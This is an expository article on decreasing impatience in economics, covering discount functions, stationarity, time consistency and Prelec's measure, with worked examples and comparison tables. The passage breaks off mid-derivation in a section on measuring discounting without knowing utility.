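# Decreasing impatience: measuring how discount rates change with delay for health and money

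## What decreasing impatience means

People regularly choose between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. A household can spend its savings this year or leave them to earn interest, and a patient may have to choose between a treatment available now and a better one with a waiting list. Economists call these intertemporal choices. Most people value a benefit less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. The simplest model uses a constant rate, as in compound interest, so each extra month of delay reduces the benefit's value by the same percentage, whether that month is the next one or ten years away.

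Decreasing impatience departs from the constant-rate model. A person shows it if she becomes more willing to wait for the better of two outcomes when both move further into the future. Economists have used the idea to explain why people save too little, put off unpleasant tasks or become addicted. It also matters for public policy, because analysts have long used the constant-rate model as their standard when weighing the costs and benefits of public programs.

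### Dated outcomes and the discount function

A dated outcome (x, t) is a benefit x that arrives after a delay t. Someone who would be equally happy with 100 euros now or 120 euros in two months is indifferent between these two dated outcomes. Her willingness to wait for 120 euros instead of 100 is then two months, the longest delay she would accept.

Getting from such indifferences to a discount rate takes a model, and the usual one is discounted utility. In this model the value of a dated outcome is

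V(x, t) = D(t) × u(x)

where u(x) is the utility of the benefit, and D(t), the discount function, is the weight the person gives to that delay. The weight is 1 for the present and falls as the delay grows. When a plan has benefits at several dates, the model adds up their discounted utilities. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the weight falls at a given delay, or −D′(t)/D(t). At a rate of 10% per month, the weight is shrinking by about a tenth of itself per month.

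The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in a five-page article in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure utility. Ordinary market choices reveal only how a person ranks things, so he imagined watching how she spreads her income over time. This required a rule that makes utility at different dates comparable, and he used D(t) = e^(−πt), with π a constant. He did not think much of the rule as psychology. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes him calling the underlying assumption "completely arbitrary" and disavowing any connection with welfare. It attributes the model's success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no experiment had shown that the model was right.

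Under Samuelson's rule, the discount rate equals π at every delay. This is exponential discounting, and it is convenient because one number describes a person's attitude to time. Frederick and colleagues point out that if the rate varies with delay, one has to specify the whole discount function.

### Moving both options into the future

In *Decreasing Impatience* (2004), the psychologist Drazen Prelec gives an everyday example of why the rate might vary. He imagines preferring a free cinema ticket tonight to a ticket plus popcorn next week. Yet he might also prefer a ticket plus popcorn in eleven weeks to a plain ticket in ten, because the difference between ten weeks and eleven hardly seems to matter. In both cases he would wait an extra week for the popcorn, so with a constant rate he would make the same choice both times.

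Economists classify preferences by how such a common delay changes them. Suppose a person is indifferent between a good outcome x at an earlier date and a better outcome y at a later one, and both dates are then pushed back by the same amount. If she always remains indifferent, she has constant impatience, also called stationarity. If she now prefers to wait for y, her impatience is decreasing. If she now prefers x, it is increasing. Because these definitions depend only on choices, researchers can test them without first settling on a utility function.

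Suppose that utility is linear, so that 120 euros is worth exactly 1.2 times as much as 100, and that the discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t), one of the simplest hyperbolic functions, with t in months. Then 120 euros in two months is worth 120/1.2 = 100, the same as 100 euros now. If the 100 euros is delayed by ten months, its value falls to 100/2 = 50. The 120 euros is also worth 50 when 1 + 0.1t = 2.4, which is at month 14. The wait a person accepts for the extra 20 euros therefore grows from two months to four, and it would be six if the 100 euros came at month 20.

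By contrast, an exponential discounter with the same first indifference accepts a wait of two months however far off the pair is. Her weight for two months is also 1/1.2, which is a constant rate of about 9.1% per month. At a delay of ten months, the 100 is worth about 40.2 to her, and so is the 120 at month 12.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, give the general rule behind the growing wait. If the larger sum after a delay t matches the smaller sum now, and the smaller sum then moves to a delay s, the new match comes at s + t + αst. In the example α is 0.1, so the matching month is 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. Setting α to zero removes the last term and brings back exponential discounting.

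### Being impatient and becoming less so

Whether impatience decreases is a separate question from how impatient a person is overall. Someone for whom money loses half its value with each month of delay would want 200 euros next month in exchange for 100 today, and she would wait at most about eight days to get 120 instead of 100. If her maximum wait is the same when the 100 is a year away, her impatience is constant, and she is an exponential discounter with a very high rate. Another person, whose discount rate starts at 1% per month and is half that after ten months, is much more patient, but her impatience decreases.

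Prelec uses the case of a leaky faucet to distinguish decreasing impatience from a high discount rate. A person may prefer fixing the faucet next week to fixing it now, but still prefer fixing it now to never fixing it. A high discount rate cannot explain this combination. If her preferences were stationary, preferring next week to this week would commit her to preferring the week after that to next week, and so on. She would then have to rank never fixing the faucet as the best option and fixing it now as the worst. Decreasing impatience avoids this because she can prefer next week to this week without preferring each later week to the one before it. Prelec notes that she will actually procrastinate only if she also fails to foresee that her preference will change when next week comes.

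### Why constant impatience gives a constant rate

Under discounted utility, constant impatience and exponential discounting are the same thing, and for single dated outcomes the proof is short. If a person is indifferent between x now and y after a delay t, then u(x) = D(t) × u(y). Constant impatience means that she stays indifferent when both move back by s, so D(s) × u(x) = D(s + t) × u(y). Put the first equation into the second and the utilities cancel:

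D(s + t) = D(s) × D(t)

The weight for a delay of s + t must equal the weight for s times the weight for t. The exponential is the only decreasing function of delay that satisfies this for every s and t.

The result goes back to Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, who studied the harder case of consumption programs that never end. He set out to show that a few simple postulates, including stationarity, logically imply impatience for broad classes of such programs. Stationarity here means that if two programs start with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which program is better. His mathematics had gaps, including an unintended implication that utility must be bounded, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) fixed in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. In their version,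 given some technical conditions, exponential discounting follows from stationarity and one form of separability, which requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow not depend on what the person consumes afterwards.

Separability is open to doubt, and Koopmans himself conceded that it was not very realistic. But Bleichrodt and colleagues consider stationarity the most critical condition empirically, because researchers have used it both to justify and to refute the model. Experimenters now use a version of stationarity for single dated outcomes, which comes from Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, notes that Fishburn and Rubinstein knew of no persuasive argument for it as a psychological assumption.

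Similar reasoning links decreasing impatience to a declining discount rate. In the running example, 100 is five-sixths of 120, so the person will wait for the 120 for as long as her discount function takes to lose a sixth of its value. Starting from now, that takes two months, as the weight falls from 1 to 5/6. Starting from month 10, it takes four months, as the weight falls from 1/2 to 5/12, because her discount rate has dropped from 10% per month to 5% by then and keeps falling. For any pair of outcomes, she will wait longer when the rate is lower because the function loses value more slowly. Conversely, if a common delay never makes her less willing to wait, whatever the outcomes, her discount rate never rises. Prelec states the equivalence in terms of the logarithm of the discount function. The slope of ln D(t) is minus the discount rate, so when the rate falls with delay, the curve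 flattens and is therefore convex.

The equivalence assumes that a person's valuations split into a utility and a weight for delay. If they do not, she may have no single discount rate at each delay, but the definition in terms of choices still applies to her.

That definition has another advantage, because choices between single dated outcomes do not determine the discount rate. In modern theory, as Fievet notes, the same preferences can go with different pairs of utility function and discount rate. Suppose that utility in the example were the square root of the amount rather than the amount itself. The exponential discounter would make exactly the same choices with a rate of 4.6% per month instead of 9.1%. Likewise, the choices that fitted a rate falling from 10% to 5% over ten months would now fit one falling from 5% to 2.5%. The assumption about utility changes the level of the rate but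 not whether it falls.

### What happens when the later date arrives

So far the person has only made choices today about later dates. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether she would later keep to those choices.

Someone with the same discount function, 1/(1 + 0.1t), chooses between 100 euros and 120 euros three months later. If the 100 is available now, she takes it, because 120 in three months is worth only about 92 to her. If the 100 comes at month 10 and the 120 at month 13, she plans to wait, because the 120 is worth about 52 and the 100 only 50. If she measures delay from the new present once ten months have passed, the 100 is immediate and the 120 is again worth about 92, so she drops her plan, even though she has learned nothing new and the amounts haven't changed.

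Strotz proved that someone who discounts by distance from the present can count on keeping to her best plan only if her discount rate is constant, which he called the "harmony case". The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same to her in 1956 as in 1957, so she has no reason to change her decision about how to divide consumption between those two years. If her rate is not constant and she foresees the problem, she has two strategies. She can commit herself in advance, even at some loss, or she can rule out every plan she would not carry out and choose the best of the rest. Strotz used the first strategy when he took his salary in twelve monthly installments instead of the nine he was offered, giving up interest he could have used. He saw nothing patently irrational in a person at odds with her later self, provided she takes the conflict into account.

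The theorem depends on how delay is measured. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on September 26. He may care about that date because it is a certain number of weeks away, or because it is his birthday. Only the first reason changes in weight as the day approaches. So a person can treat different dates differently without going back on a plan.

### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

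For a long time, economists tended to conflate these ideas. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) defined three separate properties, which differ in what changes and what is held fixed.

| Property | Date on which the person judges | Dates of the two outcomes | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant impatience (stationarity) | Stays the same | Both move later by the same amount | Does not change |
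| Time consistency | Moves later | Stay the same | Does not change |
| Time invariance | Moves later | Both move later by the same amount | Does not change |

Time invariance means that preferences do not depend on the calendar date. Whenever a person makes a decision, she measures delays from that moment and evaluates them the same way she always has. Halevy, borrowing a phrase from Peter Wakker, calls this "stopwatch time."

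Any two of the properties imply the third. In the example of 100 euros or 120 euros three months later, the person can make three judgments. She can judge the pair that starts now, judge today the pair that starts at month 10, and judge that later pair again in month 10, when the 100 euros is immediate. Constant impatience means that the first and second judgments agree, time consistency that the second and third agree, and time invariance that the first and third agree. If two of these agreements hold, all three judgments are the same, so the remaining agreement holds too. The woman who dropped her plan satisfies time invariance, since she used one discount function throughout. She does not have constant impatience, so she could not have been time consistent for all such choices.

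Constant impatience alone does not guarantee that people will keep to their plans. Frederick and colleagues describe a person whose discount rate at any given time is the same for every delay, but changes from one period to the next. Suppose her rate is 5% per month this year and 12% per month next year. This year she plans to wait three months for the 120, but next year she takes the 100.

Drouhin shows that preferences can also be time consistent without being stationary, as long as they are not time invariant. His model covers people who foresee how their tastes will change with age, so what they want for a given date depends on the date and not on when they are asked. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which a person's preferences violate stationarity, although she and her future self agree on whether she should have wine on day 10. He finds some intuitive appeal in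 time consistency but none in stationarity. Millner and Heal (2018) extend the three definitions to streams of consumption, and object that some theorists have used "time consistency" to mean stationarity and time invariance combined. Together, those two properties imply time consistency, but they are not necessary for it.

In a typical study, a participant says on a single day that she prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, and also 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Her answers violate stationarity, but they do not show that she would change her mind if asked again 30 days later. Frederick and colleagues observe that researchers seem to believe implicitly that she would. That conclusion requires time invariance, which, according to Halevy, most of the literature had assumed without saying so. He tested it by asking the same students twice.

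## How its degree is defined and what each discount function predicts

Two people can both show decreasing impatience even if one stays close to a constant discount rate and the other departs far from it. Prelec asked how to tell which of two discount functions departs more. He drew on the measure that economists use to rank people by risk aversion, devised by John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, which is the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. He wanted a similar measure for time that would not depend on the utility of the outcomes and would measure the departure from a constant rate separately from how high the rate is.

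### Three ways to rank discount functions

There is more than one way to measure a fall in the discount rate. If one person's rate drops from 10% to 9% over a month and another's from 2% to 1%, both have lost one percentage point, but that is a tenth of the higher rate and half of the lower one. Prelec compared three criteria. Writing r(t) for the discount rate, −D′(t)/D(t), they are:

- the convexity of the discount function, −D″(t)/D′(t), which is high when the function drops steeply and then levels off quickly;
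- the drop in the discount rate, −r′(t);
- the convexity of the logarithm of the discount function, which equals the proportional drop in the discount rate, −r′(t)/r(t).

He illustrated them with three functions of the generalized hyperbolic form, D(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α). For this form the discount rate is β/(1 + αt), the convexity of D is (α + β)/(1 + αt), the drop in the rate is αβ/(1 + αt)², and the convexity of ln D is α/(1 + αt). At t = 0.1 the values are:

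| Function | Discount rate | Convexity of D | Drop in the rate | Convexity of ln D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (α = 1, β = 8) | 7.27 | **8.18** | 6.61 | 0.91 |
| B (α = 2, β = 6) | 5.00 | 6.67 | **8.33** | 1.67 |
| C (α = 3, β = 4) | 3.08 | 5.38 | 7.10 | **2.31** |

At every delay, A has the most convex discount function and C has the one with the most convex logarithm. B's discount rate drops the fastest until about t = 0.29, when A's begins to drop faster. The rates are very high because Prelec plotted the functions only from 0 to 0.3 time units.

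The table also shows why the criteria disagree. In each row, as for any smooth discount function, the convexity of D is the discount rate plus the convexity of ln D, and the drop in the rate is the product of those two quantities. A person can therefore score high on the convexity of D, or on the drop in the rate, largely because she discounts heavily. For example, an exponential discounter has a convex D, which is more convex the higher her rate, although her impatience does not decrease.

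### Ending up with something worse and later

To choose among the criteria, Prelec considered how a person can end up with a dominated outcome, meaning one that is both worse and later than another she could have had. A constant discount rate rules this out.

The woman in the earlier example has the discount function 1/(1 + 0.1t), with t in months, and linear utility. Today she prefers 120 euros at month 13 to 100 at month 10, but when month 10 comes she will take the 100. Suppose she can also commit today to a third option, 119 euros at month 13.5. If she doesn't, in month 10 she will choose between the 100 and the 120.

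If she is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees her change of mind, she knows that waiting will get her the 100 euros, which are worth 50 to her today. The 119 euros are worth 119/2.35, or about 50.6, so she commits to them. She gets 119 euros half a month later than she could have had 120, because she cannot trust herself to wait for the 120.

If she is naive, she expects to keep to her plans. Suppose she can choose today to receive 101 euros at month 9.5. That is worth about 51.8 to her, and the 120 euros she expects to choose later are worth 52.2, so she turns down the 101. In month 10 she takes the 100 euros instead, so she gets less money than she refused and waits longer for it.

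An exponential discounter cannot fall into either trap, because she keeps to her plans and has no reason to settle for something worse.

The range of outcomes that lead to such choices depends on the discount function. Suppose the dominated option is the same larger outcome at a date T later than month 13. In month 10 the woman gives in to the smaller outcome if its utility is more than D(3)/D(0), or 77%, of the larger one's. Today she prefers the larger outcome at T to the smaller one at month 10 if the smaller one's utility is less than D(T)/D(10) of the larger one's. This ratio is 85% when T is month 13.5. A sophisticated person will therefore make the dominated choice if the smaller outcome has between 77% and 85% of the larger one's utility. This range narrows as T gets later and closes at month 16.

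With an α of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it closes at month 14.5, and with exponential discounting it is closed by month 13. The value of β makes no difference. The result depends on how much the proportional loss of value slows down. The trap exists only if the discount function loses a smaller share of its value from month 10 to month T than over the first three months. Equivalently, ln D must fall less over the longer, later interval, and the more convex ln D is, the longer that interval can be.

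The same calculation gives different results for Prelec's three functions. If the smaller outcome comes at 0.1 and the larger one at 0.2, with the final choice between them at 0.1, a sophisticated person may commit to a dominated option that comes as late as 0.21 under A, 0.22 under B and 0.23 under C. If the dominated option comes at 0.225, the person could choose it only under C, even though A has the highest discount rate and the most convex discount function.

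Prelec proved the general result that one discount function has a more convex logarithm than another exactly when it allows dominated choices at every combination of dates where the other does, and possibly at more. This holds for both sophisticated and naive people. The first function's logarithm is also more convex exactly when, if two people start with the same wait and then face the same common delay, the person with the first function lengthens her wait at least as much as the person with the second.

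"More" here means more combinations of dates for which some pair of outcomes would produce a dominated choice. The theorem does not predict how often a person will encounter such a combination. It also requires the date of the dominated option to be fixed in advance. If that date can be chosen freely, Prelec notes, every discount function with strictly decreasing impatience allows some dominated choice, so the test can no longer distinguish between these functions.

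He then applied the result to chores and temptations. A naive person may keep putting off a chore, such as fixing a leaky faucet, and never do it. A sophisticated person may think it best to abstain from some indulgence, but give in today because she foresees that she will give in tomorrow. A more convex ln D allows more of both kinds of behavior.

### Prelec's measure

The convexity of the logarithm gives a number for each delay:

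P(t) = −(ln D)″(t) / (ln D)′(t)

Cruz Rambaud, Maturo and Sánchez García (2023), in *Generalizing the concept of decreasing impatience*, give an equivalent but more intuitive definition of P as the proportional speed at which the discount rate falls. For the function 1/(1 + 0.1t), with t in months, the discount rate is falling by 10% per month at the start (P = 0.1) and by 5% per month at month 10 (P = 0.05). P is zero under constant impatience and negative under increasing impatience.

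Raising a discount function to a power changes the level of impatience but does not change P. The logarithm of D(t)^c is c × ln D(t), so c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P and cancels. Squaring 1/(1 + 0.1t), for example, doubles the discount rate at every delay, from 10% to 20% per month at the start and from 5% to 10% at month 10. The rate still halves over those ten months, so P is the same. Prelec also proved the converse, that two discount functions have the same degree of decreasing impatience at all delays only if one is a power of the other.

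This is also why P does not depend on utility. Choices between single dated outcomes determine the discount function only up to a power, as the earlier example with square-root utility showed, and P is the same for every power.

Prelec also interprets P through the difference between wanting something to happen and wanting it to happen soon. The woman in the example considers a chore that costs 60 now and brings 100 in five months. It is worth 100/1.5 − 60, or about 6.7, so she would rather do it now than never. Postponing both the cost and the benefit by a month raises its value to about 8.0, so she would rather do it in a month than now. An exponential discounter who finds a project worthwhile always wants to start it at once.

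Prelec therefore distinguishes two weights. D(t) determines whether she accepts a project, and D′(t)/D′(0), which he calls the impatience function, determines whether she wants to bring it forward. P equals the impatience function's rate of decline minus the ordinary discount rate. In the example, these rates start at 20% and 10% per month, which gives the initial P of 0.1 found above.

### Moderately and strongly decreasing impatience

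Cruz Rambaud and colleagues describe a benchmark for a large degree of decreasing impatience that multiplies both delays by the same number instead of adding the same time to both. Suppose a person is indifferent between 100 dollars in one week and 105 in two. Adding three weeks to both delays gives weeks 4 and 5, and with decreasing impatience she now prefers the 105. Multiplying both delays by four gives weeks 4 and 8, so the wait between the payments grows from one week to four. If she still prefers the 105, and would do so for any multiplier greater than one, her impatience is strongly decreasing. If she becomes more willing to wait when the same time is added to both delays, but not for every such multiplier, her impatience is moderately decreasing.

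For Prelec's measure, the dividing line is P(t) = 1/t. If P is above 1/t, the discount rate falls proportionally faster than the delay grows, and waits can lengthen by more than the delays do.

The table lists the discount functions that economists and psychologists use most, along with two newer families, CADI and CRDI. The Greek letters, as well as k, c and d, are constants, and k sets the level of discounting.

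| Name | Discount function | P(t) | Increasing impatience? | Strongly decreasing impatience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−kt) | 0 | No | No |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0; βδ^t for t > 0 | 0 for t > 0; undefined at 0 | No | No |
| Proportional (Mazur) | 1/(1 + αt) | α/(1 + αt) | No | No |
| Power (Harvey) | (1 + t)^(−β) | 1/(1 + t) | No | No |
| Generalized hyperbolic | (1 + αt)^(−β/α) | α/(1 + αt) | No | No |
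| CADI | c > 0: exp(−k(1 − e^(−ct))); c = 0: e^(−kt); c < 0: exp(−k(e^(−ct) − 1)) | c | Yes, if c < 0 | Yes, if c > 0, at delays beyond 1/c |
| CRDI (unit invariance) | d < 1: exp(−kt^(1−d)); d = 1: t^(−k); d > 1: exp(kt^(1−d)), up to a constant factor | d/t | Yes, if d < 0 | Yes, if d > 1, but only without the present |

### The hyperbolic family

The hyperbolic functions go back to experiments in psychology. In 1961, Richard Herrnstein used 1/t, which has no value at t = 0. James Mazur's function, 1/(1 + αt), avoids this problem. Charles Harvey studied the same function as a rule for public decisions and called it proportional discounting. His *Proportional Discounting of Future Costs and Benefits* (1995) recommends it because constant discounting gives very little weight to social benefits in the distant future. Like constant discounting, proportional discounting has only one parameter.

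Mazur's function has a single parameter, α, which is both the initial discount rate and the initial value of P. The function therefore implies that a person who discounts heavily also has rapidly decreasing impatience. It cannot describe a very impatient person whose discount rate is nearly constant.

In Harvey's earlier power function, (1 + t)^(−β), β sets the level of discounting, but P is 1/(1 + t) for everyone, so people can't differ in how fast their impatience decreases. P also depends on the unit of time. At a delay of one year, it is 0.5 per year if t is in years, but 1/13 per month, or about 0.92 per year, if t is in months.

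Generalized hyperbolic discounting, which Loewenstein and Prelec proposed in 1992, has two free parameters. α controls how fast impatience decreases, and β controls its level. As α approaches zero, the function approaches the exponential. In *Measuring Decreasing and Increasing Impatience*, Rohde (2018) stresses that β does not affect the degree of decreasing impatience in this model. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami later corrected errors in Loewenstein and Prelec's derivation.

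Even this more flexible form limits P, which equals α/(1 + αt) and so stays below 1/t however large α is. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2009), in *Non-hyperbolic time inconsistency*, show what this limit implies for the choice between 100 dollars in one week and 105 in two. If a person is indifferent between these and the 100 is then moved to week 4, the 105 must come before week 8 for her to stay indifferent. With α = 1 per week, it must come at week 6.5. Someone who is also indifferent between 100 dollars in four weeks and 105 in nine therefore cannot be a hyperbolic discounter, whatever her utility function. The limit applies only when the earlier outcome is already delayed in the original choice. If it starts out immediate, a large enough α can produce any increase in the wait between the two outcomes.

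The function also cannot model increasing impatience over an unlimited range of delays. *Discount functions for fitting individual data* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, explains why a negative α does not solve this. With α = −0.1 per month, 1 + αt reaches zero at month 10, and the formula gives no usable weights beyond that. With this α, the function works only if all delays in a study are shorter than ten months, and longer delays would require an α closer to zero.

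### Why beta does not measure the degree

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced quasi-hyperbolic discounting in a 1968 article, and David Laibson made it popular in economics in the 1990s. Every future outcome loses a fraction 1 − β of its value, on top of exponential discounting with a factor δ per period. Impatience therefore decreases only when a delay turns an immediate option into a future one. The discount rate between two future options is constant, so P is zero. The function jumps at t = 0, so it has no derivative there and P does not exist.

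Economists often treat β as the degree of "present bias", with a lower β meaning more of it. Prelec shows that this is wrong if the aim is to measure decreasing impatience, because the effect of β depends on δ. He rewrites the weight βδ^t as δ^(θ + t), where

θ = ln β / ln δ

In this form, losing immediacy is equivalent to θ extra periods of ordinary delay. With β = 0.7, θ is about 3.4 periods when δ = 0.9 but only about 0.5 when δ = 0.5.

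The same number measures how much longer a person will wait. Suppose two people with these parameters would each wait at most one period for a better outcome instead of taking a worse one now. Once both outcomes move into the future, the person with δ = 0.9 will wait up to 4.4 periods, and the person with δ = 0.5 only 1.5. Although they have the same β, the first person changes her mind over a range of waits almost seven times as wide. Prelec writes that a high discount rate "dilutes the present-bias".

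Prelec uses an extreme example to argue against measuring the departure from constant discounting by the drop in the rate. One person has β = δ = ½, and another has β = ½ and δ = 1, so she does not discount between future dates. The two depart equally under this measure because they have the same β. Prelec finds this hard to accept. Once the worse outcome is no longer immediate, the second person will wait any length of time for the better one, and her θ is infinite.

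Rohde lists applied studies that compared people or groups by their estimated quasi-hyperbolic parameters. Most of these studies also assumed linear utility. A group with a lower β may simply discount more at all delays, so a link between β and credit card debt, for example, does not isolate the effect of decreasing impatience.

Setting β above 1 does not give increasing impatience either. With β = 1.1 and δ = 0.95 per month, a benefit in one month would have a weight of 1.045, compared with 1 for the same benefit now. The person would prefer to wait even with no reward for waiting, which violates the assumption that people are impatient.

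### Constant absolute and constant relative decreasing impatience

Bleichrodt and colleagues wanted functions that could fit every individual in a study, including people whose impatience increases or decreases very strongly. They note that studies fitting hyperbolic functions to each person typically discarded about 15% of their participants. Research on risk uses two standard families of utility functions that cover both risk-averse and risk-seeking people, one with constant absolute risk aversion and one with constant relative risk aversion. Bleichrodt and colleagues built their discount functions by giving ln D the form of these utility functions.

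The first family has constant absolute decreasing impatience (CADI). Its P equals c at every delay, so the discount rate decays exponentially with delay when c is positive and grows exponentially when c is negative. With c = 0.1 per month, the rate falls by about 10% with each additional month of delay. Prelec had introduced the functions with positive c in an unpublished 1989 paper.

CADI can describe a person who is indifferent between 100 dollars in one week and 105 in two, and also between 100 in four weeks and 105 in nine. A c of about 0.345 per week fits both answers. If the first answer stays fixed, the 105 dollars that match 100 in four weeks would come at about week 7.4 with c = 0.3, and at about week 9.3 with c = 0.35. With c = 0.4, the person prefers the 105 dollars however late they come, because a CADI function with positive c never falls to zero. With k = 1, for example, its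 weight levels off at about 0.37. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider the limit at infinity unimportant for decisions within one lifetime, but they see arguments on both sides for society.

The CADI family also follows from a condition on choices. Suppose a person needs the same improvement in an outcome to accept delaying it from month 0 to month 2 as from month 2 to month 5. Under CADI, if all the dates are a year later, the two delays still require equal improvements, although the size of the improvement may change.

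The second family has constant relative decreasing impatience, or CRDI, which later papers call unit invariance. Its condition concerns multiplying the dates, so two intervals compare the same way whether the numbers stand for days or weeks. P is d/t, where d is constant and t is the delay. A d of zero gives exponential discounting, a d between 0 and 1 gives moderately decreasing impatience, and a negative d gives increasing impatience.

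For d above zero, P grows without limit as the delay approaches zero. If d is 1 or more, the discount function also goes to infinity, so it allows strongly decreasing impatience only if the dates exclude the present. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest giving the present a small positive delay instead of zero.

Both families can match any first indifference and any later change in the wait that a decreasing discount function allows. They can even be concave, with value falling slowly at first and then faster. Some experiments have found this pattern. It requires impatience to increase so strongly that P is below minus the discount rate.

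### Sensitivity to time

The part of CRDI with d below 1 came from Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, who write it as

D(t) = exp(−(at)^b)

where b is 1 − d. They read b as sensitivity to time. Under exponential discounting, b is 1, and a 1% longer delay makes the logarithm of the discount function 1% larger in size. With b = 0.5, it grows by only about 0.5%. The other parameter, a, measures impatience and marks the border between the near and the far future, which lies at a delay of 1/a. At that delay the weight is about 0.37 whatever b is.

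Lowering b therefore reduces the weight on dates before the border and raises the weight on dates after it. With a = 0.5 and the border at t = 2, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 reduces the weight at t = 0.5 from 0.78 to 0.61 and raises the weight at t = 5 from 0.08 to 0.21. When b is close to zero, the person divides time into now and later, and gives nearly all future dates the same weight. When b is very large, she treats everything up to the border as the present and nearly ignores everything after it.

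Ebert and Prelec derive the function from the requirement that if two intervals feel equally long in days, they should also feel equally long when the same numbers stand for weeks. In their example, someone finds one apple now as good as two tomorrow, and one apple in 6 days as good as two in 10 days, so the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 6 to 10 days feel equally long to her. If she also finds one apple now as good as three in one week, she must find one apple in 6 weeks as good as three in 10 weeks. A b of about 0.59 fits her answers. Prelec considers the requirement reasonable if people judge delays by how similar the numbers look, since 5 and 7 are equally similar whether they stand for days or years.

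In four experiments, Ebert and Prelec found that b was below 1 and that they could change it. In the simplest, 309 participants stated what amount today would be as attractive as a prize of 80 dollars delayed by between one day and one year. Some valued the prize at one delay, while others valued it at five delays, which drew their attention to time. Those who valued it at five delays discounted the near future less and the far future more, as a higher b implies. In other experiments, instructions to think about time and a visual cue for its length had the same effect, and time pressure had the opposite effect. Similar attempts to direct attention to money made little difference. A measured degree of decreasing impatience may therefore partly reflect how the researcher asked the question.

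### Other rankings and Prelec's doubts

Some economists have gone back to the convexity of the discount function D itself. In the study of risk, the curvature of the utility function has a direct meaning in behavior, and Kirsten Rohde looked for an equally direct meaning for the curvature of D in *Decreasing relative impatience* (2009). She defined decreasing relative impatience to provide it, and showed that under discounted utility it is equivalent to what she calls spread seeking, although the two probably have different psychological motives.

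The curvature of D affects choice. Someone with a convex D would rather have one benefit in month 8 and an equal one in month 12 than have both in month 10. An exponential discounter also has this preference. At a monthly factor of 0.9, the two spread-out benefits have a combined weight of 0.713, against 0.697 for two in month 10. Curvature is therefore a feature of time preference, but it does not measure how far the discount rate departs from a constant.

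In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2023) show how to test for decreasing impatience by offering two options that have equal value at a given interest rate. At 10% per year, for example, a person chooses between 220 dollars in one year and a split payment of 100 dollars now and 121 in two years. If utility is linear, someone with constant or decreasing impatience will accept the split at every interest rate and date, whereas someone with increasing impatience will reject it for some combination of rate and date. One rejection is therefore enough to refute decreasing impatience, provided that utility is linear.

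They also generalize quasi-hyperbolic discounting so that the extra penalty β applies in each period up to some cutoff, instead of only in the first, and δ alone applies afterwards. Under mild conditions, any discount function with decreasing impatience is proportional to a geometric average of these generalized functions with different cutoffs and parameters.

A more recent ranking has the same weakness as the plain convexity of the discount function D. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) studies benefits that last for a period, and calls one decision maker more decreasingly impatient than another if her discount function is more convex. In his test, people name the date that divides a period into two parts of equal weight. For the first ten months, an exponential discounter with a continuous rate of 10% per month would name month 3.8, and one with a rate of 20%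 would name month 2.8. Webb's definition therefore ranks the second person as more decreasingly impatient, although both discount at a constant rate.

Prelec's measure, P, is a function of delay, so two people may rank differently on it at different delays. A CADI discounter with c = 0.1 per month has a lower P than a hyperbolic discounter with α = 0.2 until month 5, and a higher one afterwards, so neither is more decreasingly impatient overall. P also requires discounted utility. In an example from Rohde, people discount larger amounts at lower rates. If the rate is 10% for 100 euros and 8% for 120, and the 100 is delayed by ten more months, a person will accept an extra 12.5 months' delay for the 120. Her impatience decreases, but P is zero for either amount because each is discounted at a constant rate. Rohde's own DI-index, which she computes directly from two indifferences, does reflect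 the decrease.

Prelec doubted that any one measure would be as successful for time as the Pratt–Arrow measure has been for risk, because decisions over time seemed to him inherently more complex. His theorem covers problems with two stages and two outcomes, and he left open whether decreasing impatience would also be useful for analyzing longer sequences of decisions. Later work has applied P to such sequences. *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (2024) uses it to study when people make an investment that they cannot undo. The paper leaves out a version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting in which the present lasts for a random time, because P is so complicated there that the effect of decreasing impatience is hard to isolate.

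## Measuring the shape of discounting without knowing utility

Prelec's measure depends only on the discount function, which nobody can observe directly. A choice between two dated outcomes reflects both how the person weighs the delays and how much she values the outcomes. Most studies separate the two by assuming utility is linear.

### How linear utility distorts the estimates

If utility flattens as the amount grows, assuming it is linear overstates the discount rate. With square-root utility, as in the earlier example, the estimate is about twice the true rate. The error also affects comparisons between health and money. *Discounting health and money* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding that utility is more concave for length of life than for money. If so, a study that assumes linear utility for both will find a higher discount rate for health even when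 the true rates are the same.

Square-root utility leaves the shape of discounting intact, but other utility functions distort that too. Suppose an outcome loses 10% of its value to an exponential discounter with each month of delay, and her utility for x euros is 1 − e^(−x/100), which levels off as the amount grows. To her, 100 euros in one month is as good as 84.1 euros now, 100 euros in twelve months is as good as 19.7 now, and 100 euros in thirteen months is as good as 17.5 now. A researcher who assumes linear utility would infer a loss of 16% in the first month but only 11% in the thirteenth. She would appear to have decreasing impatience, although her discount rate is constant.

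### Why utility cancels

The problem disappears if the researcher keeps the same two outcomes and varies only the dates. Let x be the worse outcome and y the better one. Suppose a person is indifferent between x at date s and y at a later date t. The researcher then delays x by σ and finds the delay τ that y needs for her to be indifferent again. Under discounted utility,

D(s) × u(x) = D(t) × u(y)

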